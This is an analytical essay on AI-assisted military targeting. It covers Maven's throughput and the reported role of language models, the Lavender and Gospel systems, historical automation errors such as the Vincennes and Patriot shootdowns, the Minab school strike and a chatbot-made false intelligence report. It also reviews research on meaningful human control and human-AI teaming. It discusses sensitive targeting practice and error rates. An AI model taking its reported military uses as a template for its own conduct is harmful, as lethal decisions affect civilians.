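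CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion. If it was not much more than double, US forces must have struck several hundred targets a day in 2003 without Maven, and the tenfold figure is too high. Both accounts partly fit the exercise result, because a large enough staff could once do much of this work by hand.

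Maven could apparently have handled far more targets than US forces struck. According to GZERO Media, Manson says that it processed about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. US forces struck an average of about 340 a day, so they were more likely limited by aircraft, munitions, the supply of worthwhile targets or human approval than by the software.

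AI also sped up warnings to American crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said it had cut the time intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The case for delegating is strong here because a crew may lose its aircraft if a warning comes late, but may only have to take a detour if the warning is false.

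### What the language model did

In March the *Washington Post* reported, citing three people familiar with the system, that Maven contained Anthropic's language model Claude. The report, which The News International carried in *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), said that Maven was helping with real-time targeting and target prioritization. Kane and Chaudhry make a stronger claim, that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets.

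A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that people still directed the targeting. Manson says that the language models sped up decisions but did not find targets in images. Accounts of Claude's role may differ partly because people can easily credit it with everything Maven does, including the work of its vision models.

Summarising can still affect who gets attacked. If 40 reports mention a building and the model puts five in its summary, an officer with little time may decide based on those five alone. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports, citing officials, that daily use during the air war was 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, which would average 250,000 tokens each, or roughly 190,000 words. Reading that much at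 250 words a minute would take more than twelve hours, so the models were evidently processing a great deal of text that no one had time to check.

Claude may not have been the only model involved. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that an official said Grok, made by another company, contributed to 2,000 strikes in 96 hours. But Kane and Chaudhry write that until 1 May the Pentagon had cleared only one company's frontier model for its most classified networks. If those strikes were part of the 38-day air war, Grok presumably ran on a less sensitive network.

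### How long could anyone have looked?

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That was the average gap between targets, not the time anyone spent reviewing one, because many people can review different targets at once. The available time per target is

(people reviewing at any moment × hours available) ÷ number of targets.

The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so the table uses three assumed numbers. One represents a single commander who must approve every target. Twenty is the size of the exercise cell, and 200 is one-tenth of the staff behind the 2003 cell.

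| People reviewing at any moment | 1,000 targets a day (first day) | 342 a day (38-day average) | 5,000 a day (reported capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4.2 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 200 | 4.8 hours | 14 hours | 58 minutes |

The calculation assumes that reviewers work around the clock and do nothing else, that one person reviews each target, and that US forces strike every target reviewed. Each assumption makes the estimated review time too high. If three people had to examine each target in turn, each of 20 reviewers would have had less than ten minutes per target on the first day. If they also rejected one proposal for every one they approved, they would have had less than five minutes.

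The table also assumes that all the review happened on the day of the strike, which makes the first day look worse than it probably was. Responsible Statecraft, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Maven proposed hundreds of targets in the period before the attack. Twenty people spreading the work over the ten days before the war could have given each of the 1,000 targets nearly five hours. Staff could not review in advance a launcher that appeared on the tenth day of the war and might drive away in half an hour.

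The published figures don't show whether the review was careful or almost absent. Given those figures, one person could not have carefully examined everything on the first day, but a large staff could have. Even unlimited time would not have helped a reviewer whose information was out of date, as it reportedly was for the school that US forces hit in Minab.

### Lavender and Gospel

Writers often compare Maven with two systems that Israel has used in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to attack, and Lavender scores people on how likely they are to be militants. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Lavender was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time and that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for its choices. The officer in Hill and Gerras's essay who spent 20 seconds on each target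 was using Lavender.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database that analysts use to cross-check intelligence, and said analysts examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, consider early reports that targets were approved within seconds "likely incorrect". They think the results reflected the level of confidence in a target that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

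The 10 per cent figure could mean either that 10 per cent of the people the software flags are civilians or that the software wrongly flags 10 per cent of all civilians. The *+972* account appears to use the first meaning, but Responsible Statecraft calls the figure a "false positive rate", which in statistics means the second. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people that includes 2,000 fighters, the software might flag 1,800 of the fighters. Under the first meaning, the list would also contain 200 civilians. Under the second, it would contain 9,800 of the 98,000 civilians, and they would make up about 84 per cent of the list.

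Commanders can also change the error rate without modifying the software. A system like Lavender gives each person a score, and someone has to set the minimum score that makes a person a target.

| Illustrative minimum score | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of the list who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 80 | 1,800 | 200 | 10% |
| 60 | 1,950 | 1,300 | 40% |

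Lowering the minimum from 80 to 60 adds 150 fighters and 1,100 civilians. On this account, people did exercise control in Gaza, but senior commanders exercised much of it by setting the minimum for thousands of targets at once. This is consistent with some officers approving individual names in seconds, because an officer told to accept anyone above the minimum has little left to decide.

Shereshevsky, whose experimental research found no evidence of automation bias, thinks scale is the deeper risk. Tech Brew reports that, according to a former Israeli chief of staff, one AI system could produce around 100 targets a day, roughly 730 times the rate of people, who had produced about 50 a year. The law of war permits but does not require armies to attack lawful targets, and in the past they left many alone partly because they could not find them. With enough software, an army could cause far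 more destruction without approving any unlawful strikes. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and accepts that an army set on widespread destruction might have pursued it without AI.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, makes the related criticism that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. The software may have done its job of producing targets well, but it was up to people to judge whether hitting them would win the war.

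### The missing rejections

The PLA has no comparable record because it has not fought a recent war in which it could use such systems. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, the official replied, "It is very difficult to know what's in the mind of your enemy." Nobody can therefore compare how the two countries use these systems in combat. If investigators found that American officers had approved targets too hastily in Iran, that would not show that Chinese officers would be more careful.

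American officials publish how many targets their forces struck, but not how many targets the software proposed, how many of those people rejected, or why. The first day's 1,000 targets could have come from 1,010 proposals, with people rejecting about 1 per cent, or from 2,000, with people rejecting half.

Outsiders could conclude little even from the rejection rate unless they also knew how many approved targets later proved to be mistakes and how many rejected targets had been valid.

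The people who do talk have reasons to be selective. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described Maven's role in Iran at Palantir's own conference. A commander has little incentive to announce that staff rejected half of an expensive system's proposals, or almost none of them. Some secrecy about the system's weaknesses is legitimate, because an enemy who knew when Maven performed worst could move its launchers then. But giving Congress a total of rejected proposals for the whole war, in private, would reveal much less. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

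Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, and reported that harm increased after its introduction. But the Pentagon still classifies how many strikes Maven's algorithms aided, so outside researchers cannot separate the software's effect from that of changes in commanders, orders or the number of attacks.

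## Investigated errors and near misses

After a disaster, investigators can sometimes reconstruct minute by minute what a crew's equipment displayed, what the crew believed, and who could have stopped the attack. The older inquiries concern automation built on fixed rules, not modern AI, but the operators faced the same choice of whether to trust a display.

### An airliner taken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and ships and can guide missiles toward them. Some writers cite the case as a warning against trusting machines, including P. W. Singer, who argued in *Wired for War* (2009) that the crew believed the computer over the evidence. Kahn and colleagues, by contrast, present the Navy's use of Aegis as an example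 of harm caused by people's bias against automation.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, mostly supports Kahn and colleagues. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending and accelerating toward the ship. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

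The false belief probably began with a real signal. An operator saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The equipment had probably picked it up from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and fighters shared. US intelligence had warned ships about F-14s there. Fogarty thought that a crew member had unconsciously distorted later information to fit the expected attack, a clear case of confirmation bias that he called "scenario fulfillment".

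Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Several checks could still have stopped him. The large screens did not show altitude, but anyone who compared successive readings on a smaller display would have seen the aircraft climbing. Someone on board suggested that it might be an airliner, and the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged it no threat.

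Singer's reading is also partly right, since the crew gave too much weight to one misleading signal. Better use of the data might have saved the airliner, but it does not follow that Aegis should have decided alone. The aircraft was still unidentified, flying toward a warship and not answering its radio warnings.

### Friendly jets classified as missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system killed three allied airmen after its software misidentified their aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the soldiers believed it. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, they had about one minute to decide.

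The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without its crew knowing. It also found that the battery was working without its full communications equipment, so the soldiers could not easily compare their radar picture with anyone else's. Their training had taught them to react quickly to generic threats but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

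On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had identified the jet as a ballistic missile. Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that officers ordered the launchers to be made ready but never ordered anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officers were formally on the loop but had not understood what their order would do.

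A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks and fitted this war poorly. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier produces a lot of false alarms:

share of alarms that are false = friendly flights wrongly flagged ÷ (friendly flights wrongly flagged + missiles correctly flagged)

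Suppose the software catches every missile and wrongly flags one friendly flight in 10,000. With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so 31 per cent of its alarms would be false. With 900 missiles and as many flights, less than half of 1 per cent of its alarms would be false. Soldiers had learned to trust Patriot for a war against hundreds of missiles, but they were using it in a war with so few that each alarm deserved much less trust.

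Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's bias toward the system when using Patriot with the Navy's bias toward people when using Aegis. They attribute the difference to training, doctrine and other organisational choices. They add that mishaps can happen under stress even in an organisation that has worked to reduce automation bias.

### Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the standard example of someone who was right to doubt a machine. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently set off the satellite's sensors.

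Petrov decided within about five minutes, according to his own account, which is the main source for his thinking. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar could independently confirm an attack, but only once the missiles had risen above the horizon.

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles was a good one. Suppose he had considered an attack and a fault equally likely before he saw the number. If one real attack in 50 would begin with five missiles or fewer, and half of all false alarms would show so few, the chance of a real attack falls to

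0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.50) ≈ 4%.

The figures are invented, but they show that Petrov could find a reason to doubt the satellite without knowing how it worked. His expectation about how wars begin was a preconception, like the Vincennes crew's expectation of an F-14. It would have misled him if the United States had opened with a small strike on Soviet command centres.

### A silent identification system

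On the night of 21 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet whose two crew members ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

According to Air Force Times, the Navy's investigation blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) were working properly. Ships and aircraft use the Link 16 network to share their positions and what they have detected. IFF sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Link 16 had performed badly for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The carrier group had done little about repeated IFF faults.

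Gettysburg's crew thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and someone or something had misidentified one of the tracks as an anti-ship missile. By then Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times in just over a year, so the crew had good reason to expect a missile.

An aircraft's failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is stronger evidence that it is hostile when the equipment rarely fails. Suppose nine in ten approaching objects are friendly jets and one is an enemy missile, which never answers.

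| Illustrative failure rate of friendly IFF | Chance that a silent object is an enemy missile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 30% | 27% |

A crew that thinks it is in the first row when it is in the second will be very confident and usually wrong. The screen may look the same in both cases, so the crew also needs to know the condition of its equipment.

Several checks failed before the launch. The ships had been apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea, and not every unit had received that night's air defence plan. Commanders had also reassigned strike aircraft to intercept drones and missiles, which surprised Gettysburg's captain. The group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice a problem, seeing friendly tracks where a missile was supposed to be. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

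Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the carrier group. The Navy redacted many of the report's conclusions, including who was held accountable.

### A school in the target database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. Other death counts range from about 150 to 175. Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

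The public record of the military's inquiry comes mostly from unnamed sources. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress asked for the findings in July. Common Dreams reported in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) that officials planned in October to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections.

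The error began long before the war. The site was once part of a naval base run by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as a target. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relays differing dates for the school's separation from the base, ranging from about 15 years before the strike to sometime between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite pictures showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings by 2018, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on a Bloomberg investigation.

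An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the analyst's software was not connected to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late.

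Old imagery only partly explains the error. The *New York Times* reported that the images behind the attack were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. If so, they were probably recent enough to show the playground, and someone either misread them or relied on the database's label.

### What Maven contributed at Minab

People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day. Staff finished in minutes target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars. Some people at Central Command trusted the recommendations too much, and some expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. According to the Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026), a Pentagon official involved in the inquiry admitted that they had been confident in their intelligence and that Minab showed the danger of overconfidence.

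Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign had told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though he was not reporting a finding.

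These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. A false record entered Maven, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and people approved it. None of the accounts describes a vision model mistaking the school for a barracks. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The false label would still have been in the database, and people had already failed to correct it. But a slower process might have given someone a few more hours to look at the building. Investigators would need to know how officers handled similar database errors before they had Maven, and the public accounts don't include that information.

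Other checks had weakened by then. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of its staff reviewed the school. At half an hour per target, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken ten people a little over four twelve-hour days and one person about 42.

US doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it for the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three unnamed sources, that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings that old intelligence needed to be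 verified again. If that is true, some people had recognised the general problem in time, and better software alone might not have changed the outcome.

The military was also slow to examine the intelligence after the strike. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites three unnamed sources who said that early damage assessments pointed to US responsibility within a week. Months later, leaders had still not ordered the usual third stage of the assessment, which would have helped explain the error.

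### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They look for facts that would disqualify it and, in words Erfan quotes, "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The additions suggest that staff who expected such warnings in February were relying on something Maven could not reliably do, though they do not prove that the old version malfunctioned.

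The new functions can compare only the records they can access, so they would have missed the analyst's 2019 note if it had remained in a separate system. Some targeting experts also want software to check targets against public services such as Google Maps. That might have identified the school, although an enemy could exploit such checks by labelling a barracks as a school.

Another risk is that staff will check less because they rely on the software. Suppose 1,000 proposed targets include ten serious errors, and staff working alone would catch five. If the software's new functions catch six and staff still check everything, about two errors get through. If staff examine only what the software flags, four get through, still fewer than the five that staff would miss alone. But if the software catches only four and staff don't check the targets it doesn't flag, six get through, which is worse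 than having no software check. Palantir's description doesn't include a detection rate, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), relying on four unnamed sources. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

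The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Officers are used to trusting such reports because the format normally means that an analyst has examined the evidence. In this case, the format made the chatbot's mistake look like an analyst's finding, and readers had no obvious reason to discount it.

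Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN report in which two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and discovered the chatbot's role. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying.

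People stopped this operation, which counts in favour of human control. But they had already sent up aircraft in response to the report, and they found the error only after the analyst and the people who received the report had missed it. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest before circulating it would have been much safer. The mistake also had little to do with the speed of combat. A cargo ship moves slowly, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the analyst had only seconds to identify its cargo.

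### Causes that recur

| Case | Was the machine's output right? | How people used it | Time | A check that could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Mostly | Ignored the recorded climb | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Comparing altitude readings |
| Patriot and the Tornado | No | Followed it | About 1 minute | Comparing radar pictures with other units |
| Petrov | No | Doubted it | About 5 minutes | Ground radar |
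| Gettysburg | Incomplete | Took missing signals as evidence | Two launches within about a minute | Knowing that IFF and Link 16 were unreliable |
| Minab | No, it repeated a false record | Some staff trusted it too much* | Minutes for target lists* | The analyst's 2019 note |
| Chinese ship | No* | Followed it at first* | Unclear | Reading the manifest |

\* According to unnamed sources.

The cases in the table give little support to a simple rule that people should trust machines more, or less. The Vincennes crew relied too little on the recorded data, while the Patriot soldiers relied too much on the software's classification. Both groups needed to know which of their machine's outputs were reliable at that moment.

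In several cases people treated a missing reply, label or warning as information. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, Gettysburg's display did not mark the jets as friendly, and Maven gave no warning about the school. Such an absence is useful evidence only when the equipment would very probably have identified a friendly aircraft or a school.

Someone often had information that could have corrected a mistake, but it did not reach or persuade the person deciding. An analyst had noted the changes in Minab, and the captain of USS Sides had judged the airliner harmless. Another reviewer would not have helped much if they had checked the same database entry. Three reviewers who each miss an error 20 per cent of the time would all miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time if their checks were independent, but they might all miss it every time if they relied on the same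 false record.

Expectations and time pressure were less consistent causes. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg expected an attack and mistakenly saw one, but Petrov's expectations helped him reject a false alarm. Seconds mattered for the Patriot crews, while the military had about seven years to act on the note about the school.

### Why accidents cannot give error rates

These cases became known because something went terribly wrong, or nearly did. They prove that certain failures are possible, and one is enough to refute the claim that a person in the loop will always catch a machine's mistake. But they cannot show how often people or machines fail, because nobody investigates the thousands of decisions that end uneventfully.

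Accident counts can make the safer choice look more dangerous. Suppose crews follow their software in 9,900 of 10,000 decisions and overrule it in the other 100. If 1 per cent of the decisions to follow it and 10 per cent of the decisions to overrule it lead to accidents, there will be 99 accidents from following it and 10 from overruling it. About 91 per cent of the accident reports would describe crews who followed the software, even though overruling it was ten times as likely to lead to an accident.

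Patriot's error rate also depends on the choice of denominator, as Lavender's 10 per cent figure did. In 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so two of these 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The first figure helps in judging how far to trust a Patriot alarm, and the second in judging how dangerous the system was to pilots. Neither gives the error rate of people working without Patriot's software.

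Petrov's case is also subject to selection bias, since he became famous because his doubt proved correct. In May 1987, by contrast, the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to defend the ship against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. Always waiting for more certainty would prevent some disasters like the Vincennes shootdown but allow others like the attack on the Stark.

Errors are more likely to come to light when the harm is visible. Two missiles that hit a school full of children attract journalists, lawmakers and the UN. If the same false record had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, it might have been counted in the statistics as another successful strike. Investigators also know the outcome, so they can recognise the decisive clue more easily than a crew with many other tracks on its screen could.

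A random sample would avoid much of this selection. Investigators could draw 300 of the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran and re-examine the evidence for each, whether or not anyone had complained. If they could reliably recognise mistakes and found none among the 300, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent, which would still allow for nearly 130 wrong targets.

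## Ways of keeping a person really deciding

An audit finds wrong targets only after forces have struck them. To prevent a wrong attack, the person approving it must be able to notice the mistake and refuse. This standard is usually called meaningful human control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that its legal content is still vague and contested, but a workable version requires that the person know enough about the target and the software to spot an error, have time to use that knowledge, have the authority to refuse, and be accountable for the result.

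Suppose targeting software recommends a strike on a warehouse that a military database lists as an ammunition store. The entry is seven years old, and a clinic has since moved into the building. An officer who cannot see the date lacks the knowledge to question the strike, and one who sees it but has 20 seconds to decide lacks the time to check. If the commander wants 200 approvals by morning, the officer may in practice lack the authority to refuse, even if the rules allow it.

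### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extend a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions to cover actions carried out through machines. They propose two conditions and consider both necessary.

The first is tracking, which requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. If children were at the target, for instance, the system would have to detect them and then act differently. The paper's example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The warehouse recommendation also fails the tracking condition, because it would be identical whether the building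 held shells or patients.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and must accept that others may hold them responsible for it. That person's responsibility can begin long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when they crash, but is responsible for deciding to drink. Similarly, a commander who starts using a targeting system without asking how old its data is could be responsible for an attack the next day.

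On this account, the reasons that a system tracks can be those of designers or lawmakers rather than the operator, so a weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control with nobody in the loop. The theory leaves open how reliably a system must track the facts and whose reasons count when people disagree. It is most useful for showing why a final approval is not enough. Bode (2025) similarly argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that attention to the last step distracts from earlier human choices, such as how people prepare the data.

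### Are two better than one?

Hill and Gerras rejected the assumption that a person and a machine together will decide better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The researchers compared the results on a common scale:

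*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The pooled result was −0.23 standard deviations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, people and AI together would score about 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone. The combination still did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

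Results varied widely around the average. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). On decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of answers, combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. They did significantly better on tasks such as writing than on decisions, though the gain on those tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

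| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human reviewers are more useful in some targeting jobs than in others. Analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven in 2024, so their review probably helped. But a typical officer reviewing strike plans from the best software in the Air Force's trials might make the plans worse.

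This argument for removing the person is weaker than it looks. Researchers know whether the person or the AI was better only because they tested both against right answers, and a headquarters in a new war may not know which is better. The scores also measure performance at a task, whereas the law of war requires a judgment about whether an attack is proportionate. The loss may also have shrunk over time, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022–23.

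Later evidence doesn't support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the work. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

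Riedl and Weidmann (2026) found a more encouraging exception in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data on 667 people who answered maths, physics and moral reasoning questions, first alone and then while talking to a language model. People got 55.5 per cent right alone. Talking to GPT-4o raised their performance by an estimated 24 points, and talking to a much weaker model, which scored 39 per cent by itself, raised it by 16. People improved even on questions the model could not solve.

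The researchers then applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice and explanations but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. A box around a truck or a ranked list of targets is closer to this one-way advice. Letting officers question the software might therefore help, provided its answers don't shift to match their opinions.

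### Judging before seeing the answer

One way to reduce anchoring is to have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's. An analyst would look at the warehouse, write down what it seems to be, and only then see the label "ammunition store". This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

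*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes a test in which 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, ask for the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
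|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs cut the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64 to 48 per cent, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions where the AI's advice was wrong.

The table also implies that forcing designs have a drawback. If overall accuracy was the same and people with forcing designs did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done roughly five percentage points worse when it was right. On these figures, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69 to 65 per cent with an AI that erred on only 5 per cent of questions. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. A commander might accept the lower accuracy anyway, since approving a clinic as a target by mistake is much worse than rejecting an ammunition store.

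Experts respond less predictably. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, this independence did not improve their accuracy much. Answering first can make people anchor on their own judgment instead of the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses data on defendants' risk of reoffending and reaches the compatible conclusion that judging first can improve how much people rely on AI overall without helping them tell good advice from bad.

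The effect on speed seems modest. Fogliato's radiologists took about as long whether they saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 doctors, cases took an average of 631 seconds when doctors saw the AI's answer first and 688 when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall scores were also similar, at 85 and 82 per cent, but doctors who saw the AI's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

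The trial also found that the language model's diagnoses were closer to the doctors' when it had seen them. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the model along with the case, and it was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent in matching cases where it had not seen them. A headquarters that wants two independent opinions must therefore hide the analyst's judgment from the model as well as the model's from the analyst.

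### Confidence, dates and explanations

A displayed confidence score should help people rely on the software when it is likely to be right and check it when it is not. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence levels significantly improved people's performance, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference across its experiments. A score can help only if it is accurate, and a vision model's score of 95 per cent normally describes how well a picture matches the model's training data. It does not reflect anything that may have happened since the picture was taken.

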